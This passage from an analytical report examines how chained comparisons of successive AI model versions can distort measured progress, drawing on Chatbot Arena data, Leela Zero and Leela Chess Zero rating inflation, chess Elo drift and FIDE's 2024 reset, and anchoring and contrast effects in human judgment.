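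The size of the wins matters here because their direction alone is very weak evidence that preferences are consistent. The three pairs in a triangle have eight possible combinations of winners, and six of those fit a ranking. Luo and Liu calculate that at least eleven triangles sharing one item must all give consistent rankings before chance can be rejected as the explanation at the usual 5% level.

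Xing applied the loop test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two AI models. Dropping ties and any pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, which gives 43 independent loops. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes, unexplained. Chance produces some mismatch too, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets in which Bradley-Terry was true. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations, and only 0.8% of them reached 4.2%.

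The result held when Xing set the minimum at 50 or 200 votes per pair, but weakened (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win. The excess was largest for coding prompts, which may need the most attention, but there were too few votes to rule out chance. Xing does not attribute the mismatch to attention, because mixing different prompts and voters can also produce it, as the coding and writing example above shows.

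The mismatch is also small. After allowing for chance, using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, while an even yes-or-no choice carries one bit. Luo and Liu also found a strong common ranking among eight models in the LLaMA group when they analyzed Arena votes. One set of scores explained 80% of the variation in results across languages, compared with an average of 26% for random winners. In the Pythia group, the Bradley-Terry test found differences between the models, but Luo and Liu's test could not distinguish the pattern from chance.

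So Bradley-Terry looks like a good approximation for a public leaderboard, but that is less reassuring for a long chain, where small discrepancies could add up if they mostly went in the same direction. The Arena study can't show whether they would, because its models came from many developers and did not form a sequence.

### How a change in sensitivity adds up

Xing's model also shows how scale drift enters a chain. Suppose that a model goes through 20 equal improvements, each worth 0.2 log-odds to the original judges. The true total on their scale is 4. After the tenth round, the judges become twice as sensitive, perhaps because the developers hire specialists or give the judges more time. Each later improvement now registers as 0.4, and the chain gives

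10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.4 = 6.

If sensitivity had halved instead, the total would be 3. In Xing's reanalysis of an experiment on judging the angles of bars, the most sensitive participant was six times as sensitive as the least sensitive, so replacing some of the judges could have an effect of this size.

The developers would see the win rate rise from 55% to 60% and probably conclude that progress had sped up. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct that conclusion. Xing shows that each label carries information only about the product of sensitivity and the difference in value, not about either one separately.

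The error affects decisions as well as charts. A promotion test might accept a new version only if it wins at least 58% of comparisons with the current one. Apart from chance, this test would reject every version in the first ten rounds and accept every version in the last ten, although all the improvements were equal.

A skip comparison can reveal the change in judges only if its loop includes judgments from before and after the change. If the new judges make every comparison in the loop, all the log-odds double, and the links still add up to the direct result. Suppose instead that the old judges compared version 9 with version 10 (log-odds 0.2), and the new judges compare version 10 with version 11 (0.4) and version 9 with version 11 (0.8). The links add up to 0.6, which is 0.2 less than the direct result. With 400 comparisons of each pair, this gap is only about one standard error.

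Comparing the first version with the last would not resolve this either, because the original judges would put the gap at 4 and the newer judges at 8. The gap of 6 obtained from the chain is not measured on either group's scale.

### Traits that grow with each version

Criterion drift could arise in a chain even if judges never changed what they cared about. Suppose that each new version makes ten fewer errors per hundred answers and also writes answers that are 50 words longer. The judges care only about errors, and they prefer the newer version 55% of the time. Let u be the reward for making ten fewer errors and v the reward for 50 extra words. If these two changes always come together, the comparisons show only that

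u + v = 0.2.

The correct solution is u = 0.2 and v = 0, but u = 0 and v = 0.2 fits equally well. A fitting method that discourages large weights would set both to 0.1. The next model could then gain as much reward by adding 50 words as by removing ten errors, and adding words is easier.

Real answers vary more than this, and some newer answers will be shorter but more accurate. Such pairs allow the reward model to separate the effect of length from that of accuracy, as long as it can detect errors. If it can't, it may use length as a substitute for accuracy, because length is easy to detect and longer answers tend to win. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the related point that how developers choose the answers in a pair determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

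A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues gives the size of the effect in an extreme case. Suppose the winning answers all come from one source and the losing answers from another, and each is drawn independently for a given prompt. The best-fitting score is then

score = log(probability of the answer from the winning source / its probability from the losing source).

If developers always label the newer version's answer as the winner, this score measures how typical an answer is of the newer version. Say 60% of the newer version's answers are long, compared with 30% of the older version's. Being long then raises the score by ln((0.6/0.3)/(0.4/0.7)), or 1.25, even if length makes no difference to quality. Shi and colleagues' method, which uses no judge, comes close to this case.

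The effect would be much weaker with real judges. Suppose the newer version wins only 55% of the time and length doesn't affect the judges' choices. A reward model whose only input is length would then give long answers a bonus of 0.11. If its inputs also included what the judges were responding to, the bonus would be almost zero.

New comparisons may also correct the mistake. If the next version is longer but no more accurate, judges who don't care about length will prefer it only half the time, which is evidence against rewarding length. The mistake is more likely to last if accuracy and length keep rising together, or if old comparisons greatly outnumber new ones.

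The closest experiment used different models rather than successive versions of one model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*More is Less*, 2025) trained six small language models to refuse harmful requests. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In one set-up, the preferred answers all came from the stronger GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model being trained. In another, both answers came from the model being trained, and a reward model chose between them.

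When GPT-4o's answers were the winners, training error fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could easily separate winners from losers. Yet the resulting models were much easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on their own answers. The researchers concluded that the models had learned superficial differences in style. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between the set-ups, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

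This supports one part of the argument, that training can reward features that identify a source when that source always wins. But two versions of the same model differ far less than GPT-4o and a small model do, and in a real chain the newer version often loses.

In some experiments, answers grow longer over repeated rounds of training. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a model trained without a length penalty wrote answers about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. Its length-adjusted win rate was only 12%, far below the unadjusted figure. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several repeated-training methods reached 2,400 to 3,300 tokens (word fragments) per answer by the third round, while their length-adjusted win rates stalled.

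However, these results have a simpler explanation that requires no confusion between length and version. The AI judge in the 2026 experiments was known to favour longer answers, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes how each round of training reinforces long answers that judges preferred in the round before. A loop test would not detect a steady preference for longer answers, because a fixed bonus for every extra word adds up consistently along any path.

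The idea that a chain causes criterion drift by favoring whatever grows with each version is therefore still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it with a judge whose choices are known not to depend on length, training one reward model on its judgments of pairs from successive versions and another on its judgments of pairs from a single version. If the hypothesis is right, only the first should learn to reward length.

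## Go and chess programs rated against their own previous versions

Volunteer projects that train Go and chess programs have rated very long chains of versions, each by its results against the one before it. In several cases, somebody later played matches between versions that the chain had not compared directly. These records are the closest thing to a natural experiment on moving references, because the rules of the game determine who won and anyone can run an old version unchanged.

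### Leela Zero and an unchanged opponent

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers' computers play games with the current best neural network on both sides, and the project trains new networks on those games. In 2018, each new network played about 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won at least 55%. On its chart, the project set random play at 0 and gave each promoted network its predecessor's rating plus the Elo difference implied by their match. By July 2018 the ratings were approaching 12,000. The gap between that figure and the published rating of about 4,700 for a version of AlphaGo means little, because the two scales had different zero points.

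An outside program offered a better check. Facebook AI (2019) made its Go program, ELF OpenGo, freely available, partly as a benchmark for other researchers. An early network, ELF v0, was much stronger than Leela Zero's best in May 2018. Leela Zero's volunteers played it against successive versions of their own program and rated it each time from the result. Since ELF v0 never changed, its rating should have stayed roughly constant. Forum participants compiled these figures in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a thread started by chut (2018):

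| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero network | Its rating | ELF v0's win rate | ELF v0's rating | ELF v0's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | between #130 and #131 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 | 468 |
| 20 May | #141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 | 375 |
| 29 July | #157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 | 168 |
| 30 July | #159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 | 236 |
| 16 August | #166 | 12,065 | 74% | 12,247 | 182 |
| 25 August | #172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 | 146 |

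Between 4 May and 30 July, ELF v0's rating rose by 882 points, although the program did not change. Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points, so ELF's lead shrank only from 468 points to 236. Measured against ELF, Leela Zero had improved by 232 points, or about a fifth of the gain on its chart. The proportion was similar by 25 August, when the chart had risen by 1,506 points since early May and ELF's lead had shrunk by 322 points, or 21% of that rise.

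The estimate is rough. If each match ran to about 400 games, sampling error alone means the real share for May to July could be anywhere from 14% to 28%. The estimate also depends on the dates chosen, and ending a day earlier, with network #157, gives 28%. The project was then moving to a larger type of network, and the first of the larger networks did worse against ELF than #157 had, despite their higher ratings. From #157 to #172, ratings on the chart rose by 430 points, while ELF's lead narrowed by only 22.

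Leela Zero did keep getting stronger, as the chart showed, but the chart was badly wrong about how much. In a short match some time later, with equal time for both sides, its network #213 lost 19 games to 18 against ELF v2, a newer version of ELF.

### Lucky winners

Part of the inflation comes from the promotion test itself. Suppose a candidate is as strong as the current network. Over 400 games it will win 200 on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. It needs 220 wins to pass. Since wins come in whole numbers, the threshold is counted from 219.5, which is 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so its chance of passing is 2.6%, or 1 in 39. A participant in chut's thread gave the same figure. A candidate that passes this way is rated at least 35 Elo points too high, and about 41 on average. Equally unlucky candidates fail the test and don't enter the ratings, so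 their errors don't offset this one.

Candidates that really are better also need some luck to pass. The table gives results calculated from the binomial distribution for a match of exactly 400 games.

| True win rate against the current network | Chance of promotion | True gain in Elo | Average gain credited on promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0 | 41 |
| 51% | 6% | 7 | 42 |
| 52% | 12% | 14 | 43 |
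| 53% | 23% | 21 | 44 |
| 55% | 52% | 35 | 48 |

The gain credited to each promoted network hardly depends on its true gain. A project whose networks improve by 7 points at a time will therefore produce much the same chart of ratings by promotion as one whose networks improve by 21, although it will need more candidates to reach the same number of promotions.

Vargo, another Go player, started *LZ's progression* (Vargo, 2018), a long discussion of Leela Zero's results. One contributor estimated that most networks passing the test would really win about 52% of games against their predecessors, which would mean the chart overstated progress by a factor of three. A contributor to *Self Elo* (Borrmann, 2018), a discussion of the chess version, also put Leela Zero's inflation at about three. Luck alone could explain the factor of five found against ELF only if the typical promoted network's true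 win rate against its predecessor were 51.2%. That is conceivable, since most candidates failed the test, but nobody knows the true distribution. The project could also stop a match early once the result looked clear, which increased the effect of luck.

In the extreme case, a bug makes every network play at random. The same contributor to Vargo's discussion pointed out that the charted rating would still climb. About one candidate in 39 would pass and gain some 41 points, so the rating would rise by roughly one point per candidate for as long as the project ran.

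### Specialization against close relatives

The other likely cause is that each network played an earlier version that was nearly identical to it. Such networks share strengths and weaknesses, so a small improvement can decide many games between them but help little against a program with a different style. One experienced player in chut's thread suggested that Leela Zero's networks had improved in the skills they shared while keeping weaknesses that ELF could exploit.

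Fresh games can separate specialization from luck. Replaying a promoted network's match against its predecessor removes the luck but keeps any specialization. A match between an early and a late network from the same line does much the same, because its result didn't decide which networks were promoted. If luck explained all the inflation, the late network should beat the early one by about as much as it gained against an outsider. Specialization would make its lead over the early network larger.

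Vargo played such a match. Multiplying the odds from eleven promotions between 22 April and 14 May 2018 implied that the newest network would beat the oldest in 93% of games. It won 78 out of 100. In Elo terms, its lead in the direct match was 220 points, or 48% of the 456 implied by the promotions, with a margin of error from about 30% to 66%. A later test matched network #212 against the one ten versions earlier. If each version had beaten the previous one in 55% of games, #212 would have been expected to win 88%, but it won 32 of 50, or 64%. That is 29% of the implied Elo lead, although with only 50 games the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 57%.

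Direct matches between related versions confirmed roughly a third to a half of the charted gain, compared with a fifth in matches against ELF. We would expect this if luck caused much of the shortfall and specialization caused some more. But the matches covered different months and the samples were small. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, could also shrink the lead in a direct match.

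Vargo's eleven promotions allow one tighter comparison. The charted rating rose by 229 points between the network that played ELF on 4 May and network #136, which played it a few days later. If 48% of that rise had held against any opponent, ELF's win rate should have dropped from 93% to about 89%. Instead it was 94%. Specialization would explain this, but so might chance, and a contributor to the discussion noted that the project had changed its playing conditions at about the same time.

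The clearest sign of something beyond luck comes from a much smaller board. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), including Leela Zero's creator, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, trained versions of Leela Zero on a 7×7 board, where near-perfect play is within reach and real progress must soon stop. Yet each phase of training produced at least one network that solidly beat the current best, for as long as the researchers kept the run going, even after the style of play had stopped changing. When they matched networks that were not consecutive, they easily found cycles of three or more in which each network beat the next, sometimes by much wider margins than luck would produce in a 400-game match. The researchers thought the problem was mostly peculiar to the tiny board, and noted that tests against fixed opponents and older networks had shown real improvement in the full-size Leela Zero.

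### Leela Chess Zero drops the promotion test

Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero, lets us examine a chain without selection. On 29 March 2018, its developer Gary Linscott announced in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018) that new networks would pass unless they were more than 50 Elo points worse than the current one. Supporters of the change argued that a strict test could trap the program at a point where every small change made it weaker, and that DeepMind's AlphaZero had worked without any test.

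Michel Van den Bergh raised statistical objections to the project's progress chart in the same discussion. The project used the same matches to choose networks and to measure them, which caused the bias towards lucky winners. He thought it was a more serious fault that each match used only a few openings, while the networks' favourite openings changed over time. Successive matches therefore measured strength in different positions, so there was no reason for their results to add up.

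By May 2018 the project was accepting every network, including those that lost. Albert Silver, in *LCZero* (2018), then played hundreds of games between three of them:

| Network | Official rating relative to #223 | Rating in direct play |
|---|---|---|
| #223 | 0 | 0 |
| #253 | +241 | −8 |
| #303 | +311 | −57 |

According to the chart, the program had improved a good deal, but in direct play it had got slightly worse. Selection can't explain the gap because no selection took place. Random error adds up over the 80 links, but at about 450 games per link it would typically total 110 to 150 points, and the gap for #303 is 368.

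Specialization is one possible explanation, and Van den Bergh's point about openings is another. The official matches began without a fixed set of openings, so their results reflected opening knowledge that a test with set openings would miss. The period was also unusual. The developers' own investigation, *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018), found several bugs and concluded that the largest problem was overfitting, because training used each position about 14 times on average instead of the ideal once. Silver saw #303 repeatedly ignore attacks on its own king. The case shows that a chain can miss a real decline even with no promotion test, but it can't show how much a program without these problems would specialize.

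Chains without a promotion test can also understate progress. In April 2018, the official chart rated network #92 as 130 points weaker than #83, but #92 came out 20 points ahead in a direct match. Daniel Shawul, who was training his own chess program, reported in *best way to determine elos of a group* that adding up the results of 200-game matches placed a network trained on 40,000 games below one that played at random, although the trained network was at least 100 points stronger when the two met. In the same discussion, Van den Bergh blamed the unreliability of such ratings on the random error that builds up along a chain.

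The project's developers found that self-play mostly overestimated progress over longer periods. The Leela Chess Zero FAQ warns that it tends to exaggerate gains compared with games against other engines, and *lc0 training* (2018) recommends estimating strength from matches against engines of known strength. According to the Leela Chess Zero blog, one training run reached a self-play rating above 11,000 when a realistic figure was 3,400 to 3,500. Some of that difference exists only because the self-play scale set its zero at random play. The project then switched to a rating method that fits all results at once.

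### Rating against many opponents

After their experience on the 7×7 board, Morandin and colleagues stopped rating networks through a chain of previous versions. Instead, each new network played 100 games against each member of a fixed panel of 15 networks of different strengths, taken from earlier runs. The 15 win rates reflect a network's style as well as its strength, and the researchers combined them into a single score, using the weights that best separated the networks they had tested.

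A panel score has no meaning outside the project, so for the 9×9 board the team returned to Elo ratings but based them on different matches. In a further paper, *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) compared about 1,000 networks in some 13,000 pairings, with at least 30 games in each. Every network played those 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away from it in the same training run. One in four also played a slowly changing panel of 16 networks, and one in three played its counterpart in a separate run. A single fit to all the results produced the ratings. With these varied opponents and no strict promotion test, the design dealt with both narrow opposition and luck.

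The ratings of the last few networks still looked inflated, possibly because those networks had mostly played weaker opponents. The researchers also found that a single number captured the differences less well among mature networks, which more often formed loops where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

A rating based on a single opponent can mislead even if that opponent is unrelated. David Wu, in *CGOS source on github* (2021), observed that in some pairings of strong Go programs, perhaps 30% of the games entered one complicated opening where one side regularly ran into a blind spot. A rating based on such a pairing would largely measure which program played that opening better. The same caution applies to the one-fifth figure for Leela Zero, since ELF v0 was the only opponent used.

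More recent work suggests that a narrow set of opponents can limit learning as well as distort measurement. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained programs to play simulated badminton against saved copies of themselves. When the opponents were mainly recent copies, improvement levelled off after about 3 million training steps. When Ding switched at that point to a broader pool, drawing 70% of opponents from the program's history, improvement continued until 5 to 6 million steps. This pattern held on average over five runs, though individual runs varied. Ding rated all versions against a fixed pool of 30 opponents, with 200 rallies per pairing. That pool included many old copies, so it may have favoured programs trained against old copies.

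### What carries over to preference data

Selecting winners that were partly lucky inflates measured progress in preference data in almost the same way. If a developer launches a new model only when it wins at least 55% of 400 comparisons, and then adds up the winning margins, the total will overstate progress by the amounts in the table above, whether the judges are people or AI models. New comparisons made after the launch decision would not have this bias.

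It could also affect the reward model, if developers train on the comparisons from successful launches and discard those from failed ones. A version that truly wins 52% of the time would then win about 56% of the comparisons in the training data, and the reward model would slightly overrate whatever distinguishes that version. Keeping the comparisons from failed launches in the data would avoid this.

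Specialization probably carries over less well to language models. A Go program reacts to its opponent's moves, so it can win by steering the game into positions that its predecessor handles badly. A language model usually writes its answer without seeing the rival answer, so it can't exploit a weakness in it. It could still learn to write answers that look good next to its predecessor's, but only if judges' opinion of an answer depends on the answer it is compared with. Go records can't show whether it does, because Go games involve no judge.

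The lack of a judge also makes the Leela Zero case clear. ELF v0 and the rules stayed the same, so ELF's 882 extra points had to come from the way the chart worked. If people re-rated an old AI model and its score rose by the same amount, the judges might have changed instead. Criterion drift also can't occur when the only criterion is winning. In the terms used earlier, Leela Zero's inflation was scale drift, with a point on the chart representing about a fifth of a point of strength against ELF.

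Leela Zero's networks learned from the moves and results of individual games, not from the program's rating. Match results only decided which network would play the next games. Ding likewise used ratings to summarize results afterwards, not as a reward. An inflated rating chart could mislead people following the project, but it didn't affect what the program learned. By contrast, the next AI model learns to increase a reward model's scores, so an error in those scores can change the model's answers and, through them, the next round of comparisons.

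## Chess ratings when all players improve together

Leela Zero's rating chart overstated the program's progress about fivefold. Human chess ratings can instead hide progress, because a player's opponents are usually improving too. Today's players cannot play against past players at their former strength, so researchers have looked for other evidence of improvement, such as draw rates and the quality of moves.

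### How a pool gains and loses points

After each game, a federation changes a player's rating by

K × (actual score − expected score).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The Elo curve converts the rating difference into an expected score, and the update factor K sets how fast ratings move. If both players have the same K, one gains as many points as the other loses.

If ten equally strong players, all rated 1500, improve by the same amount over a winter, they will still score 50% against each other, so on average their ratings will stay at 1500.

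Then an eleventh player joins, who is as good as the others but starts at 1300. An established player is expected to score 76% against someone rated 200 points lower, but scores 50% against the newcomer, and so loses about 5 points per game (0.26 × 20). Points keep moving to the newcomer until the ratings are level. The eleven players have 16,300 points between them, so they all end up at about 1482. The original ten have each lost 18 points without playing any worse.

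Federations often give new or young players a larger K. If the newcomer's K is 40, he gains two points for every one that an opponent loses. This adds points to the pool, and everyone settles at about 1490. But it doesn't help when two improving juniors play each other, as the statistician Jeff Sonas notes in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024). Both have the larger K, so their game adds no points to the pool, however much they have improved.

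*The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) points out that retirements also make the average rating drift if the players who leave are systematically above or below average. When everyone has the same K-factor, a player who enters at 1300 and retires at 1700 has permanently taken 400 points from the other players.

Scoring rules can also create points. According to *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026), the ranking of national football teams gives the winner of a penalty shoot-out 0.75 points and the loser 0.5. The total is 1.25 points instead of 1, so teams that often reach the knockout stages gain more than their results justify.

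Arpad Elo, who devised the chess rating system, thought that improving players deserved extra points but should not take them from players whose strength was unchanged. Batty (2026), in *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*, tries to follow this principle for programming contests held from 2001 to 2024. Batty's system gives participants a small bonus and raises newcomers' starting rating by about 51 points a year. Batty chose these numbers to predict contest rankings as accurately as possible. But the predictions depend only on rating differences, so accurate predictions don't show that a rating of 1500 meant the same in 2024 as in 2001.

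### More draws at the same rating

Draw rates are a clue to the general level of play because strong players draw more often. Before the pandemic, players rated 1700 drew about 27% of their games against opponents with the same rating, and players rated 2300 drew 40%. Ratings don't capture most of this information. If four more games in every hundred end in a draw, and each side would otherwise have won two of them, average scores and ratings stay the same.

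*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) uses this clue to study 3.9 million classical games played between March 2015 and November 2023. It compares games from before March 2020 with games from September 2021 onwards, leaving out the period when the pandemic disrupted tournaments. The median rating fell from 1951 to 1928, which should have meant slightly fewer draws, but the draw rate rose from about 24% to 28%.

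They then looked for the earlier rating that best matched the draw pattern at each later rating. The best straight-line conversion was

earlier equivalent = 560 + 0.792 × later rating.

A later rating of 2000 therefore matches an earlier rating of 2144, and 1700 matches 1906. The gap is larger for weaker players, and a 100-point difference between players in the later period corresponds to only 79 points in the earlier one. In reward terms, both the level and the scale changed. The conversion removed 94% of the squared discrepancy between the two periods' draw rates. Although Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted it only to draws, it also removed 93% of the discrepancy for White wins and 94% for Black wins. This is only partly an independent check, since the three probabilities must add up to 100%.

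Draws also became more common between the same two players. Among pairs who met in both periods with the same player taking White, the draw rate rose from 30% in the 87,309 earlier games to 34% in the 77,450 later ones. The rise was still about four percentage points after allowing for the players' ratings. A change in who enters tournaments, or in who plays whom, can't explain this increase.

The repeated pairs also count against a purely statistical explanation. If established players had merely lost points to underrated newcomers, a player rated 2000 would be stronger than before, so games at that rating would end in more draws. But two players whose actual strength had not changed would draw with each other as often as before.

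There are two reasons for caution about this increase. Players who returned after the pandemic may differ from those who didn't. The draw rate in these pairs was also already rising before the pandemic, by about 0.4 percentage points a year at given ratings. Over the five years between the midpoints of the two periods, that trend would add about two points, so perhaps only half of the increase was new. In the full sample, the pre-pandemic trend was half as steep.

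If players did improve, the gains were widespread. Ben-Moshe and Genesove compared how individual players' ranks changed across the pandemic with how they changed over similar periods before it. Expected future ranks differed by at most 0.2 percentile points between the two periods. If only some players had benefited, they should have overtaken the rest.

The researchers suggest that better chess software was responsible. In September 2020, the free program Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions, and the new version was about 130 Elo points stronger than the last. But their data contain only players, ratings and results, so the researchers can't tell who used an engine or what anyone learned from it. The release also came during the pandemic, when many people switched to online play and may have changed their attitude to risk. A rating of 2000 that corresponds to an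 earlier 2144 could reflect more cautious play as well as better play.

### Checking ratings against the moves

Scoring each move with an engine, without using the players' ratings, can help separate caution from skill. In work cited by Ben-Moshe and Genesove, Shin and colleagues found that professionals' moves in Go, where draws are very rare, improved after neural-network programs appeared.

Kenneth Regan and others had earlier used chess engines to test the popular belief that ratings had inflated. For *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth collected games from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09 in which both players were rated close to the same round number, such as 2400 or 2500. They had Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time, evaluate up to 50 moves in each position. They left out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

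In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth fitted a model in which a player is less likely to choose a move the further it falls short of the best one. The model describes skill with two numbers, one for sensitivity to small differences between moves and one for consistency in avoiding bad moves. They converted these numbers into an "intrinsic" rating, using a formula based only on the 2006–09 games. If ratings had inflated, a player rated 2500 in the 1970s should have an intrinsic rating well above 2500.

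| Official rating | Intrinsic rating, 1976–79 | Intrinsic rating, 1991–94 | Intrinsic rating, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

The averages of the three columns are 2455, 2450 and 2464, which show no sign of general inflation. The players of the 1970s come out about 20 points higher than those of 2006–09 at 2500 and 2600, but lower at 2300 and 2400. The researchers treat the last digit as noise, and they could easily have overlooked a drift of about 20 points, but inflation of 100 points would have been hard to miss.

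Part of the dispute is about what inflation means. Anatoly Karpov led the world list in 1981 with 2695, whereas 35 players were above 2700 in July 2026 (Howard, 2026, *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*). Ratings have inflated if 2700 is supposed to mark a contender for the world title, but if it is supposed to mark a level of play, the engine evidence suggests that today's players deserve it. The rating formula doesn't guarantee that a number will keep its meaning for thirty years, so the points entering and leaving the pool must have roughly matched the improvement in play.

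The method has weaknesses. At the search depth used, Rybka's own strength was probably between 2650 and 2700, so it was grading some players better than itself. Regan and colleagues acknowledge that their model may favour positional players over tactical ones, because it doesn't measure how difficult a player makes things for the opponent. Results for single tournaments can also be erratic. Garry Kasparov's intrinsic rating was 2813 at Linares in 1993 and 2481 there a year later. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, a later review by Haworth, Biswas and Regan, lists the absence of inflation among several counter-intuitive results that need further investigation.

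Engine grading has also shown ratings lagging behind real improvement. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, Regan (2023) estimated the current strength of young players who had studied and played online during the pandemic but had few officially rated games. He based the estimates on their age, their old rating and the time that had passed. At an open tournament in Astana in July 2023, he adjusted 63 of the 108 players upwards, which brought the average for the whole field to 2341, close to the 2347 indicated by the quality of the field's moves. This suggests that many young players had become stronger, which makes caution a less likely explanation for all the extra draws. It is weaker evidence about adults.

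### FIDE resets the scale

By then, the ratings overstated the differences in strength between players. Sonas compared actual with expected scores over five years of games and found that players with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of 76%. A 68% score corresponds to a lead of about 131 points. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were about 60% of the published ones.

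This was scale drift, and results can reveal it because favourites win less often than predicted. A level shift leaves no such trace.

Sonas blamed the way players got their first rating. In 2010–13, some newcomers started too low and others too high, and the effects roughly cancelled out. After 2015, far more players started near the bottom, most often between 1000 and 1199. On average, they immediately gained points from established players, who were then slightly underrated themselves and took points from their next opponents.

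FIDE, the world chess federation, also described the problem as deflation caused by earlier rule changes. On 1 March 2024 it raised every rating below 2000 by

0.40 × (2000 − rating).

FIDE raised a 1000 rating to 1400 and a 1500 rating to 1700, which shrank the gap between them from 500 points to 300. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players* reports that FIDE raised the ratings of about 350,000 players and left nearly 70,000 unchanged. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400. To stop newcomers from starting too low, it now calculates a player's first rating as if they had also drawn two games against 1800-rated opponents. In Sonas's simulation, making these changes in January 2022 would have removed about two-thirds of the mismatch between expected and actual scores over the next two years.

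Keeping 2000 fixed was a choice. Sonas thought that deflation had reached the top players too, because the number of players rated 2200 or higher had stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 since 2010 while the rest of the list grew rapidly. But in 2011 Regan and colleagues had used a population-growth curve that assumed no drift to predict that this number would soon level off, so the steady count is consistent with either deflation or no drift.

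Engine data give FIDE's formula some independent support. Regan found that the share of moves matching the engine's first choice rose almost linearly with rating above 2000, but departed from that line at lower ratings. Extending the line downwards would put players rated 1000 close to 1400, and a related measure put them at about 1335. This assumes that the relationship should be linear, which Regan questions. He proposed going further and using move quality to reset the whole rating list. A reader objected that human ratings should depend only on games between humans, and Regan replied that engines would set only the starting point.

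Complaints continued after the reset. The blogger vladchess (2025) reported in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* that ratings above 2000 were still falling, and ChessBase's *FIDE ratings May 2026* (2026) suggested that deflation might have reached elite players. Both relied on the ratings themselves, which can't show whether the players had become weaker.

The US federation adjusts its ratings more gradually. It monitors established players aged 35 to 45 and tries to keep their ratings near the level of late 1997. *Ratings Committee Report* (Glickman, 2026) found that ratings had rebounded modestly after recent changes made it easier to earn bonus points, but were still below the target. The method works if players of that age are about as strong as their counterparts in 1997. If engines have made them better, holding their ratings steady would hide the improvement.

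AI developers could miss progress in the same way if both answers in every comparison come from the newest model. Its answers will win half of their comparisons with each other no matter how good they have become, so the developers would need an outside measure, such as a count of factual errors, to see improvement.

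## Experiments on anchoring and contrast in human judgment

Preference data consist of opinions, unlike game results, and a better model could change the judges' opinions as well as the answers they read. A judge who has spent a month reading better answers may become harder to please, or may start to assume that anything from the new model is good. Psychologists and economists have studied both possibilities, mostly outside AI.

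### Two opposite effects

Anchoring pulls a judgment towards a reference value the judge has seen, even if the value is irrelevant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

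Sequential contrast pushes a judgment away from the previous item, so an average answer looks worse after an excellent one. A judge who has grown used to good answers would therefore rate the next answer too low under contrast, but too high under anchoring.

### Contrast in markets, interviews and hiring

When a US company announces its quarterly earnings, its share price responds to the surprise, the gap between the announced figure and analysts' forecasts. Hartzmark and Shue (2017), in *A Tough Act to Follow*, tested whether the response also depends on the surprises that large companies announced the day before. Companies usually set their announcement dates weeks ahead, so whether an announcement follows good or bad news is largely luck. For the same earnings news, returns were 0.53 percentage points lower when the previous day's surprises were in the top tenth than when they were in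 the bottom tenth. Surprises from two or three days earlier had no significant effect. The distortion disappeared over the next 50 trading days, which suggests that investors had misjudged the news rather than learned something useful from the earlier announcements.

The finding may not be robust. A master's thesis, *Contrast effects in reactions to earnings announcements*, found no contrast effect among large US companies in the 21st century as a whole. It found one between 2009 and 2020, but that result did not hold after controlling for the month.

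In *Assimilation Effects in Financial Markets*, Fich and Xu (2023) found the opposite in a similar setting. They studied takeovers announced the day after other companies in the same broad industry had reported earnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in the earnings surprise raised the buyer's return by 0.32 percentage points, whereas they calculate that the same increase lowered returns by 0.16 points in Hartzmark and Shue's data. Fich and Xu argue that contrast arises when the earlier item is a concrete standard for the later one, as one earnings report is for another, and that the opposite happens when the earlier item only creates a general impression. A Nobel prize winner, for example, improves the reputation of a whole university department but makes individual colleagues look less impressive. By this reasoning, reading earlier answers should make judges of AI models harsher, while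 hearing that a new version is good should make them more generous.

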